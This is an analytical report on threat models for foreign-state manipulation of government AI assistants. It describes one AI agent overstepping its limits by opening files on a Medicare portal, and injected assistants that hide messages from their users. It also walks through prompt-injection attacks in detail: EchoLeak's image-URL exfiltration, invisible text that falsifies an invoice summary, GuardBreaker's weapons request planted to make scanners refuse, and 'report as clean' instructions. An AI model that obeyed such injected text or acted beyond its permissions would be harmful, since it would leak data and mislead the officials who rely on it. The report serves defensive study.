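# Foreign state manipulation of government AI assistants: threat models and security requirements

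## Government AI assistants and the material they read

Government AI assistants are language-model tools that officials use to search, summarise, translate, draft or act on official material. Diplomats use these assistants to condense reports and prepare for meetings, and soldiers and defence civilians use them for planning papers, logistics and routine administration. Two American systems, StateChat at the State Department and GenAI.mil at the Department of Defense, together had more than 1.7 million users by the summer of 2026.

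Much of what these assistants read comes from outside the government that runs them. At an embassy, this includes notes from the host country's ministries, local press, company filings and emails from strangers. A foreign state that can influence this material, or how a supplier builds the underlying model, may be able to make an assistant leak information, mislead the officials who rely on it, obstruct their work or take actions that none of them wanted. How far such an attempt could get depends largely on which text reaches the model, what else the assistant can open, and what it has permission to do.

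### Context, retrieval and tools

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. When an official types a request, the software around the model combines the department's standing instructions, the request and any accompanying documents into a context, which is all the text the model receives for that task. The model processes the context as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). It computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the end and repeats until the answer is complete.

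Any part of the context can therefore affect any part of the answer. The software labels the parts to distinguish a department's instructions from, say, a foreign newspaper article, and developers train models to respect the labels. But the labels are just more tokens in the same sequence, and the model has no separate channel for instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in material that an assistant will read.

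A model's training data does not include last night's cables, so departments use retrieval to supply recent material. Software searches a document store or the web for passages that match the question, then copies the best matches into the context before the model answers. In June 2026, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office moved GAMECHANGER, a search tool of this type that covers more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026). At the State Department, a tool named FAMsearch answers policy questions from the department's 30,000-page Foreign Affairs Manual, according to IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook*. Officials wrote or at least approved the documents in both stores.

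The version of Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil checks its answers against cached Google search results, a feature meant to reduce invented facts. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reported that some service members disliked having this on by default because they feared that web results could corrupt the answers. Their worry is reasonable, because when an assistant retrieves material from the open web, a single question may bring text by a dozen strangers into its context without the user having chosen any of them.

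Tool calls let a model take actions as well as produce text. The software gives the model a list of available tools, such as an email client or a personnel database, and the format for requesting each one. If the model's output matches that format (for example, a "send email" request with a recipient, a subject and a body), the software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. An agent is an assistant that repeats this loop over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. A chatbot only answers, so a person has to act on a wrong answer before it has any effect outside the conversation. An agent can carry out a mistaken action itself, such as sending an email, before a person has a chance to correct it.

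Agents are becoming easier to connect to more systems. Executive Gov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency is updating its ChatDIA assistant to work with agents and with the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside systems. Kinney, the agency's chief AI officer, said that how agents should interact with one another is a question of tradecraft that needs further work.

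### Classification and impact levels

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which means keeping information from people not entitled to it, from integrity, which means protecting information from alteration or corruption. A manipulated assistant can breach confidentiality by passing a negotiating position to the other side, or compromise integrity by giving the negotiator a false account of what the other side wants.

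Classification deals mainly with confidentiality. The US government marks national security information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the harm that disclosure would do. Much unclassified material also needs protection, and the State Department calls it Sensitive But Unclassified while the Pentagon calls it controlled unclassified information. Separate networks carry the different grades. The State Department's manual describes two enterprise networks, OpenNet and ClassNet. ClassNet handles information up to Secret and connects to the Pentagon's secret network, SIPRNet. Top Secret material travels on another network, JWICS.

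The Pentagon assigns cloud systems impact levels according to the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and level 6 covers secret data.

An impact level describes how data is protected, and a classification marking describes the harm that would result if the data leaked. Neither indicates whether a document's author is trustworthy. A letter from a hostile ministry can be correctly marked and stored on a secret network, and a Google result can enter the context of a model cleared for impact level 5.

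Assistants also strain the schemes because they combine documents so easily. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave the hypothetical example of an assistant with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. If asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the assistant could produce an assessment of military weakness that appears in none of the sources. Lee's company sells security products and he cited no actual incident, but intelligence services have long worried about the same problem with human analysts, and an assistant reduces the work to one question.

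### StateChat

The State Department deployed StateChat, its first generative AI chatbot, in 2024. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) reported that the tool uses technology from Palantir and Microsoft, and that the department would use it to help choose the members of its promotion panels. In April 2026, Amy Ritualo, the acting chief data and AI officer, put the number of users at roughly 58,000, according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026). By June, StateChat had over 62,000 users and had reached 98% of US diplomatic posts, MeriTalk reported, citing the department's playbook on generative AI.

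The 98% is easy to misread. It is the share of posts where somebody uses the tool. Among employees the share is lower, about 78% if one sets 62,000 users against the workforce of 80,000 given in the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. (The fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies, put $18.2 million into the programme.)

The *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026) reports that the first StateChat prototype had no connection to internal systems, took hours to process an uploaded document, and allowed each user a single conversation, which it deleted after 24 hours. Its roughly 150 testers soon showed that they needed document uploads and links to the department's data. After a security approval that took about a year, StateChat could draw on cables, internal reports and files in SharePoint, Microsoft's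 shared document store. According to the playbook, the tool would have had little to offer without such sources. The same need to be useful pushes every assistant of this kind towards reading more.

Cables, the formal reports that posts send home, form the core of what StateChat reads. The department produced an average of 6,300 a day in 2023. They count as internal material because American officials write them, but those officials work from news reports, trade analyses and diplomatic communications, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*. Text of foreign origin therefore reaches the assistant under an American author's name. For example, a cable about a meeting at a foreign ministry may consist mostly of what the ministry chose to say.

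The department's plans for agents moved quickly in 2026. In April, Ritualo said the department was still exploring their use. She named the relocation of diplomats, which happens every two or three years and involves dozens of systems, as a good candidate, and she ruled out letting agents make foreign policy decisions. In July, the playbook described a scenario in which a diplomat drafts a cable on visa policy while three agents work unprompted: one flags relevant guidance, another checks related cables and a third suggests formatting. Later in the year, Kelly Fletcher, the chief information officer, described Beacon, an agent already in service that handles personnel, moving and IT requests inside Microsoft Teams. Supervisors can approve employees' requests there without opening another system. In MeriTalk's *State CIO Kelly Fletcher*, she gave Beacon a C for quality and promised improvement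 within three months. She also said that the department had introduced generative AI at the classified level and that she wanted employees to build agents for their own workflows.

Staff have already used the platform under StateChat for more than 120 internal projects, including tools for managing life-threatening crises. An outsider who knows what StateChat can access does not know what all of these projects can access, and it would be surprising if every office in the department knew.

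### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 to all military personnel, civilian staff and contractors, about three million people. The portal began with Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that all three are cleared at impact level 5. The ChatGPT version offers chat, file uploads, projects and custom assistants that users can set up for repeated jobs such as travel forms.

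Published user counts for GenAI.mil rose from 1.2 million in April to 1.6 million in June. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the count at almost 1.7 million at the start of July. The September figures conflict. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the platform and about half a million did so nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more users in a single week than Mazol's total. Mazol was probably repeating the July count, which the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may have made obsolete, though the two officials may also have been counting different things. On either figure, more than half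 of the department has tried the platform. Mazol said there were roughly 80,000 generative AI users when the second Trump administration took office.

The number of agents is even less certain. In April, a Pentagon official said that staff had built 100,000 of them in about two weeks (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026). CDAO wrote of "hundreds of thousands" in June, while Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, gave a figure of more than 100,000 custom agents in July. None of these counts distinguishes agents that can change records in another system from saved sets of instructions that only answer questions. That distinction matters most for security, and many of the 100,000 may well be harmless sets of instructions.

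Some of the uses are still serious. Jacob Glassman, the official who gave the April figure, told a short-staffed team to write a report to Congress with GenAI.mil, and said the team called the report their best in five years. An Army team working with the 101st Airborne Division built an agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Both accounts come from people promoting the technology and give no error rates, but they show that the output reaches well beyond the office that produced it.

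Sources conflict on whether GenAI.mil already runs on classified networks. Edwards wrote in July, citing Defense One, that the platform hosted products from several companies at impact levels 6 and 7. But the same article quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that the department was "looking at" higher classification levels, and in September Mazol still described bringing frontier models to the secret and top secret networks as a future step. The officials' own words are the better evidence, so as of September 2026 the firmly established clearance was level 5, and the classified networks were the next step.

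### Other governments

Less public detail is available on other countries. *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) describes a British Foreign Office triage tool for routine consular emails. A language model drafts replies about lost passports or marriage documents, and an officer approves or edits each one. Anyone in the world can write to a consulate, so this assistant reads the least controlled material of any deployment described here. The stakes are low because the assistant's role is limited and an officer reviews each reply.

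In 2024, Kazakhstan's prime minister watched a demonstration of a system that writes the minutes of cabinet meetings and assigns follow-up tasks. Slunkin does not establish that the cabinet later used it. Such a system would read mostly what ministers say, which is hard for an outsider to influence, but distorted minutes could lead officials to carry out a decision that nobody made.

### Common tasks and what they expose

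An assistant's exposure changes with its task, and the same assistant may do very different work in one morning. In the table below, the second column shows who could influence the assistant, the third what it could disclose or mix up, and the last what it could do directly if manipulated. The entries describe typical arrangements; individual deployments grant more or less access.

| Task | Who writes the material read | What else the assistant can reach | What it can do |
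|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising incoming correspondence | Foreign ministries, other embassies, companies, members of the public | Earlier correspondence, the user's mailbox, shared files | Summarise, rank by urgency, draft a reply for an officer to approve |
| Translation | Foreign officials, courts, companies and media | Often only the text itself; in a general chatbot, also the rest of the conversation and uploaded files | Produce a version that a reader without the language cannot easily check |
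| Open-source research | Anyone who can publish on the web, including state media | A search engine, and internal reports if the same tool covers both | Select sources, answer with citations, choose which pages to open next |
| Drafting cables, briefings and reports | Mostly colleagues, though their texts relay foreign officials and foreign press | Cable archives, policy manuals, SharePoint files | Produce text that enters the official record after review, where later searches may retrieve it |
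| Acting through tools | The user, and whoever wrote the messages, forms and tool results that the agent reads on the way | Mail, personnel, logistics and IT systems, as far as its permissions go | Send messages, file or approve requests, change records, start other agents |

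## What counts as manipulation by a foreign state

A foreign state manipulates a government AI assistant when it deliberately makes the assistant serve that state's ends against those of the officials who use it. The state may act through its intelligence service, a company it controls or hackers it directs. It may interfere with any part of the assistant: the documents in its context, the stores that supply them, the connected tools, the settings or the model itself.

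The word "deliberately" excludes a good deal of bad output. Suppose a state news agency publishes a false casualty figure for a domestic audience, and another government's assistant repeats it in a briefing. This would not count as manipulation, because nobody aimed the figure at the assistant. It would count if the agency had spread the figure over hundreds of websites because it expected assistants to retrieve it. Often the text alone will not show which happened. The difference may not matter to an engineer trying to keep false figures out of briefings, since the same filter would catch both, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to expel a diplomat.

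Whether an act counts as manipulation also depends on whose ends the assistant serves. A recruited official who asks StateChat for cables and passes them to a foreign service is committing ordinary espionage, because the assistant is doing what its user asked. It would be manipulation if the same official altered a shared document so that colleagues' assistants misled them.

Private contractors make it hard to tell state attackers from non-state ones. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) describes a contractor that was building a platform to run more than 100,000 fake social media accounts and planned to sell it to its own government and to foreign clients. Such work becomes a state's act once the state buys it or directs its use, but outsiders rarely see the contract.

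### Neighbouring problems

Most news about states and AI concerns hackers who use AI as a tool. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how the North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. According to the February edition (2026), the Iranian group APT42 gave Google's Gemini a target's biography and had it devise a persona that the target would be likely to answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers similar abuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026.

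In all these cases the hackers are the model's users, and the victim may have no AI at all. Both problems can occur in one operation, for example if a spy uses a model to write a message that later manipulates a ministry's assistant. Only the manipulation of the assistant falls under the definition.

Theft is a separate threat. A thief may want a model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, or the research behind them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reported that UNC6508, a Chinese state group, was seeking proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. Someone with ordinary access can also copy a model without breaking in, by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation.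 Google Threat Intelligence Group found one such campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, and attributed the distillation attempts it disrupted to companies and researchers.

Neither kind of theft changes what the original assistant does for its users. But theft can make later manipulation easier, because an attacker who holds a copy can test attacks on it in private until one works.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. The Chinese group APT31 tried this on Gemini by posing as a security researcher trying out a testing tool. A jailbreak can be worded much like an injected instruction, and in its May report Google calls this kind of role-play a simple form of prompt injection. A jailbreak differs from the manipulation of a government assistant in that the user is the attacker rather than the victim.

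Open persuasion is harder to separate from manipulation, because a diplomat's job includes influencing foreign officials. An ambassador's one-sided note is still open persuasion when an assistant summarises it, since the official reading the summary knows who wrote the note and can discount it accordingly. The note becomes manipulative if its effect depends on how the assistant processes it. For example, the ambassador might include text that a person would not see, or word the note so that a summary drops the condition attached to an offer. One useful test is whether a careful official who read the whole original would have been affected in the same way.

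The result of this test is unclear for a 400-page annex that no official would have read in full. Negotiators buried awkward terms in annexes long before language models existed, and it would be odd to reclassify the practice as manipulation now. It is better to count such a case only if the state arranged the text with an AI assistant in mind.

Finally, an agent can do harm with no state behind it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No foreign state is known to have directed the agent, and it was not an assistant working for Australian officials, so the incident is not counted among the attacks described here. OpenAI had failed to control its agent. From the portal's side, such an intrusion might look the same if a state had planted the instruction that caused it. Investigators would need the agent's own logs, which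 record what it read before it acted, to tell the difference.

### Four goals and five positions of access

A state may manipulate an assistant to obtain information, mislead officials, cause an action or obstruct work. What the attacker must do depends on the goal.

To obtain information, the attacker must get the assistant to put it somewhere the attacker can read it, such as an email, a web request or a draft that an unsuspecting official then sends. Misleading an official doesn't require such a route, because an official who believes a false summary will act on it. To cause an action, the attacker needs the assistant to have a tool and permission to use it. Obstruction requires the least, because an attacker can make an assistant refuse a task or fill its context with junk without knowing what else the assistant can access.

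One goal can serve another. Sending an email is an action, and it is also an obvious way to get information out.

How much of this an attacker can attempt depends on its access. The table lists five kinds of access, roughly in order of difficulty for an outsider.

| Position | What the attacker controls | What it takes | Goals most within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish openly | Web pages, state media, public code and data | Very little, but the attacker cannot choose who retrieves the material | Mislead |
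| Send material that will be read | A letter, email, form or file addressed to the target | An address and a plausible reason to write | Mislead and obstruct; the other two if the assistant has suitable tools |
| Control a trusted correspondent or line | A real sender's mailbox, or the connection between two offices | Intrusion, interception or a willing correspondent | The same, with less suspicion and the chance to alter genuine messages |
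| Sit inside a supplier | The model, its training data, a connector or an update | A recruited employee, legal pressure on the company, or intrusion | All four, across many customers, though hard to aim at one |
| Sit inside the network | Stored documents, settings and user accounts | An insider or a successful intrusion | All four, precisely aimed |

The order is different for some states. A foreign ministry already has the second position, because other governments expect and read its letters. A state with a large AI industry may find it easier to pressure a domestic supplier than to break into a foreign network. In the most serious version of an attack through a supplier, the supplier's model would have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance one actor's interests across many situations.

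Material can move from one position to another, which can give an attacker with only the means of the second position some of the benefit of the fifth. For example, if an officer files an assistant's summary of a hostile letter in a shared archive, colleagues' assistants may retrieve it months later as an internal document.

### What states add, and what restrains them

Criminals have already attacked AI software on a large scale, so what could a state do that they could not?

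Manipulation by a state differs from manipulation by criminals partly in how long it can last, because criminals need a payoff, while a state can support work that yields nothing for years. SecurityWeek describes the UNC6508 campaign as multi-year. A state that wanted to mislead an assistant could spend a year supplying accurate, useful material from one source and then add a single false item during a crisis.

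States can also intercept messages. An embassy's communications usually pass through networks whose operators the host government licenses and can compel to cooperate. Good encryption prevents the host from reading or altering messages in transit, so interception is most useful against correspondents who don't use it, including much of the public that writes to a consulate.

A third advantage is that states can place or recruit people inside companies. North Korea has placed IT workers in foreign companies under false identities for years, and ETV Bharat reports that AI tools now help them write résumés and sound convincing in interviews. A worker hired this way by a software supplier would hold the fourth position without hacking anything. Intelligence services can also recruit existing employees through money, ideology or threats against relatives.

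The last advantage is official standing. A department has to read diplomatic notes from a government that hosts its embassy, whereas it can filter out a stranger's email as spam.

Much of this also makes a state easier to identify. Text planted in a document stays in the target's files, in readable form, with a record of where it came from. Hidden instructions in a note from the state's own ministry would come close to proving its involvement, so a state that wants to deny involvement has to give up the advantage of its official standing and write as someone else. A target that identifies the state anyway can expel diplomats, impose sanctions or attack in return.

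The attacker may also lose its access. An intelligence service that secretly reads an embassy's email through a compromised mailbox could keep doing so for years. Using the mailbox to manipulate an assistant risks that access, perhaps for one distorted summary, so many services would rather keep reading. They have more reason to take the risk shortly before a war or a decisive negotiation, when immediate confusion is worth more to them than future information.

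These restraints are weakest between states already at war. Russia has little left to lose in its relations with Ukraine, so its attacks on Ukrainian targets are better evidence of what is technically possible than of what Russia would risk against a target such as the US State Department.

### GuardBreaker

The clearest published example of a state-linked group trying to interfere with an AI system through what it reads comes from that war. In August 2026, the security company ESET described a malicious script that the group UAC-0099 had used early in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The attackers had put a request for help building a nuclear weapon in one of the script's comments. A comment is a note for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the program.

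A language model that inspects the script reads the comment along with the code, and developers train models to refuse requests of this kind. ESET concluded that the attackers wanted an AI scanner to refuse and stop before reaching the malicious part of the file. It named the technique GuardBreaker and called it a very simple attempt at prompt injection. In the terms used above, the attackers sent material they expected a machine to read, and their goal was obstruction.

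The evidence of intent is good. The comment does nothing when the script runs, so it has no other obvious purpose. In other recent attacks, the same group also checked for IDA and Wireshark, which analysts use to examine malware and network traffic.

The evidence linking the script to UAC-0099 is also good. The script installs MATCHBOIL, a program for delivering further malware, which ESET says only that group uses. The evidence linking the group to the Russian state is weaker. ESET calls the group "Russia-aligned", while Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, calls its members Russian state hackers. Markovic also says the group has passed targets to Sandworm, a unit linked to Russian military intelligence. This suggests a close working relationship but doesn't establish that anyone in the Russian government ordered or knew about the comment.

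ESET did not name the target or say whether it was a government body, and the group usually attacks the transport and energy sectors. ESET inferred from the comment that the attackers thought the target's defences might use AI, but it did not report finding an AI scanner there.

ESET also did not report that the trick had worked. It may have backfired, because a request for nuclear weapons advice inside a script would alert any person who opened the file. If the target's systems pass the file as clean after a refusal, the attacker succeeds, but if they send it to an analyst, the comment has drawn attention to the malware. ESET therefore recommends that a missing answer trigger further checks.

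The idea predates UAC-0099's use of it. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, described the same approach in June, in spyware that opened with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. ESET lists several similar cases from attacks on public software packages. One package contained an instruction to report it as clean, and another repeated a single phrase tens of thousands of times to use up the model's context. None of these accounts names a state. UAC-0099 may have copied a technique already in circulation, which would fit how little effort its comment took.

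In GuardBreaker, a group with ties to a state deliberately tried to manipulate an AI system. The attempt falls just short of a confirmed case because two parts of the definition remain unproven: that the state directed it, and that the intended target was a government's assistant.

### States and AI systems in the threat reports of 2026

In February, Google reported that during 2025 it had observed no direct attacks by the state groups it tracks on frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time. Its summary extended this finding to generative AI products more broadly. Nearly all the state hackers in the report were using AI for help with code, translation or phishing.

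The May report's section on AI as a target found that frontier models remained hard to compromise and that attackers were going after the software around them: the libraries, the connectors to outside data, and the "skills" that give an agent new abilities. The main culprit was TeamPCP, a criminal group. In March it had claimed responsibility for compromising several widely used projects, including LiteLLM, which connects an organisation's software to models from different companies. The group used its access to steal passwords and cloud keys, and made money from them through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs.

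No state took part, as far as the report shows, but the method would suit a state. Any portal that offers several companies' models, as GenAI.mil does, needs a component that does the same job as LiteLLM. Google warned that intruders with access to an organisation's AI systems could use its internal models to find and extract sensitive information at scale. In September it added that TeamPCP's apparent success, and the public release of its malware, would probably lead others to imitate the group.

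The September report also found that the targeting of AI research and models had spread beyond AI companies to organisations that use AI in government, the military and healthcare. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of UNC6508, which is a case of theft.

In November, Google reported that a suspected state group, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, had tampered with an assistant in use. The group is linked to North Korea, and its victims were cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe. It used fake recruiter profiles to lead people to fake meeting sites, where it persuaded them to run supposed diagnostic scripts. The attackers then reached the firms' code repositories and edited a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After that, opening Claude Code automatically downloaded a backdoor, here meaning a program that lets intruders back into a computer. Hindustan Times' *Threat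 actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes the report's statement that the group was "exploiting native AI agent execution hooks", commands that an agent's software runs automatically at set moments.

This attack did not deceive the language model or involve it at all, and the attackers could have done something similar with many other programs that run commands at start-up. The same attack on a ministry would still meet the definition, because "assistant" here means the whole tool, and the tool would have acted for a foreign state against its user. A definition limited to deceiving the model would exclude this attack and leave settings files and connectors, the parts that attackers had most success with in 2026, outside the threat model.

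None of these cases involves a state manipulating another government's assistant, but that is only weak evidence that such attacks have not happened, because the companies can see only some of the places where they might occur. Google observes the use of Gemini and the break-ins investigated by Mandiant, its incident response business. Anthropic observes the use of Claude. If a foreign service hid instructions in a letter to a ministry, the best record would be in the ministry's own logs, and a government that found the instructions might well classify the discovery.

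A more ordinary explanation may account for much of it. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in November that attackers were "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster, and mostly were not using groundbreaking methods. State hackers have less reason to try an unproven attack on an assistant as long as a fake recruiter or an unpatched server gets them in. That could change as governments give agents more access and permissions.

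## Instructions hidden in documents and messages

To carry out indirect prompt injection, an attacker only needs to get text in front of the assistant, which doesn't require a break-in. Governments accept text from outsiders through many channels, including email addresses, visa forms, tender portals and public consultations. GuardBreaker, the refusal trick in the Ukrainian malware, was a crude attempt at obstruction. The same technique can also make an assistant leak information, write a false summary or misuse a tool.

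### How an injected instruction takes effect

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a test scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The mailbox contains a marketing email from the attacker, with a passage addressed to the assistant. The passage asks it to mark another message, about a contract deadline, as read and to leave that message out of its answer. The attack then works as follows:

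1. The attacker's text enters the context. The assistant calls its mail tool, and the software copies the recent messages into the context, including the attacker's.
2. The model has no enforced boundary between data and instructions, so a label that marks the email as data does not stop it from acting on a sentence inside.
3. The model follows the text. Training has made it good at carrying out instructions, and a request to tidy a mailbox looks like part of the job it is already doing.
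4. A tool or the answer itself carries out the effect. The mail program receives a correctly formatted request from an authorised account and marks the message as read. The user gets a neat summary with the deadline missing.

The user sees no warning in the answer. Many products log the agent's tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these logs are too long and complex for most people to check.

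The user may not see the injected text in a document. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) lists white text on a white background, tiny fonts, file metadata, images and invisible characters as hiding places. In Rzeczpospolita's *Biała czcionka na białym tle pułapką na prawnika*, the Polish security specialist Łukasz Nowatowski notes that an assistant may process a message before its user has read it, in which case the instruction does not need to be hidden. Any document that an assistant reads, including a diplomatic note, can carry such text.

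### Why the flaw may be permanent

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

He starts with SQL injection, a flaw that security specialists have known about for nearly 30 years. A visitor to a website types database commands into a field meant for something harmless, such as a surname, and the database runs them. This flaw can be fixed completely because a database handles commands and data differently. Programmers can send the two separately, and the database will then never run a surname as a command, whatever it contains.

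He continues that a language model does not distinguish between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, mark passages as data, or scan for suspicious text, but all of these methods add that distinction on top of a technology that lacks it. He concludes there is a good chance that no one will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

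He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and limit the damage. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

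The claim about how models work is uncontroversial for current models, and David C limits it to those. A future design might have a separate channel for instructions. The conclusion that the problem is permanent is less well supported, because a distinction that a model has only learned could still become very reliable. The argument rules out a guarantee against hidden instructions, but it doesn't establish how low their success rate can go.

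People often argue that training and filters have already greatly reduced the success rate of prompt injection. In tests of its browser extension, Anthropic found that its own attack program succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of attempts without safeguards, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports strong results for a later model, but also cites OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

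David C accepts that such measures help, so much of the disagreement is about how low the remaining risk must be. Ministries already accept that clerks sometimes fall for a forged letter. But clerks differ from one another, while thousands of officials may use the same model, so a text that works on one official's assistant has a fair chance of working on the others.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a widely used product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. The company Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported the flaw to Microsoft. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and the public learned of it in June.

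*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Copilot. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like normal business but contains instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asks Copilot a question and retrieval selects the email as relevant, the instructions cause Copilot to copy sensitive details from its context into the web address of an image. The chat window fetches images automatically, so the request for the image sends the details to the attacker. The employee has to use Copilot but does not need to click on anything or open the email.

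Microsoft had defences against each part of this attack. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the attackers had worded theirs as a request to the human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The browser refused to load images from unapproved sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch the attackers' web address. The injected text also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer gave no sign of the attack.

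Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a real victim. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind because it worked against a real product. It is still more worrying than a test on a purpose-built system, because Microsoft had expected this type of attack and built layered defences against it. The repairs closed this route for taking data out of Copilot, but they could not give the underlying model a boundary between instructions and data.

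### Forcepoint's invisible text

In 2026, the security company Forcepoint tested whether hidden text could falsify a summary, using a small email summariser built for the test. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes two emails that looked almost identical in Outlook. One contained 472 characters of invisible text, nearly half of what the model received. The text included a false amount and date for an invoice, and instructions for the model not to mention the notice.

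Gibney set the criteria for success in advance and had each email summarized ten times. All ten summaries of the altered email gave the false amount, more than five times the real one. None included the real contact person or deadline or mentioned the notice, so a reader would have seen no contradiction.

Gibney's ten out of ten result is weaker evidence than it sounds because he set the model to its least random setting, which made the ten runs close to one run repeated. He used one message and one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and deliberately left out all the usual protections. The test shows that a careless design can fail completely without the user noticing, but it does not measure how often a well-built assistant would fail this way.

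### Text that stays behind

The EchoLeak email had no effect until the assistant retrieved it to answer a user's question. Instructions hidden in any store that an assistant searches can work the same way. If a document containing them is in a shared archive, it can affect every user for whom the assistant retrieves it, until somebody finds and deletes it.

Deleting the document may not be enough if the assistant saves notes from one conversation for use in later ones. If injected text gets the assistant to save a false fact or a standing preference, the software will add that note to the context of later tasks that don't involve the document. In *The hidden security risks of using AI agents for everyday tasks*, Spargo calls this memory poisoning and lists it among the risks of ordinary agents. Dziemian and colleagues also cite earlier research on injected text that spreads from one agent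 to another. The success rates below count only effects within a single task, so they exclude both memory poisoning and spread between agents.

### Attacks seen in use

EchoLeak and the Forcepoint test were the work of researchers. The attempts that people have made on real targets are mostly simpler.

Some of the clearest examples of hidden instructions come from the courts. In Brazil, a petition instructed the court's AI system to treat it superficially and not to challenge its documents. The system flagged and blocked the instruction, according to Smith. The court fined two lawyers the equivalent of about $16,000, Rzeczpospolita reported, but both deny having inserted the text. In Connecticut, a man representing himself put tiny white text in his filings that told any AI reviewer to agree with him. The court discovered the text and withdrew his right to file electronically. It also said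 that it did not use AI to review filings, so an AI may never have read the text.

In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were also developing tools to target AI agents. In October, the security company Barracuda found phishing emails that contained hidden instructions for AI assistants alongside the usual lures for people, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. These emails are good evidence of attempted attacks, but a company that only scans incoming mail can't tell whether any assistant followed the instructions.

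These cases probably understate the threat. They became public because a filter or a reader noticed the text. A competent injection leaves the user with a plausible answer and no reason to look at the source.

### Success rates in controlled tests

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports an early government measurement of these attacks. CAISI tested agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments that include an office and a bank. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, and tried them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other environments. The model is long out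 of date, but the gap between 11% and 81% is still a good reason to distrust tests that use only old attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues report the results of a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted and Opus 4.5 in 13.

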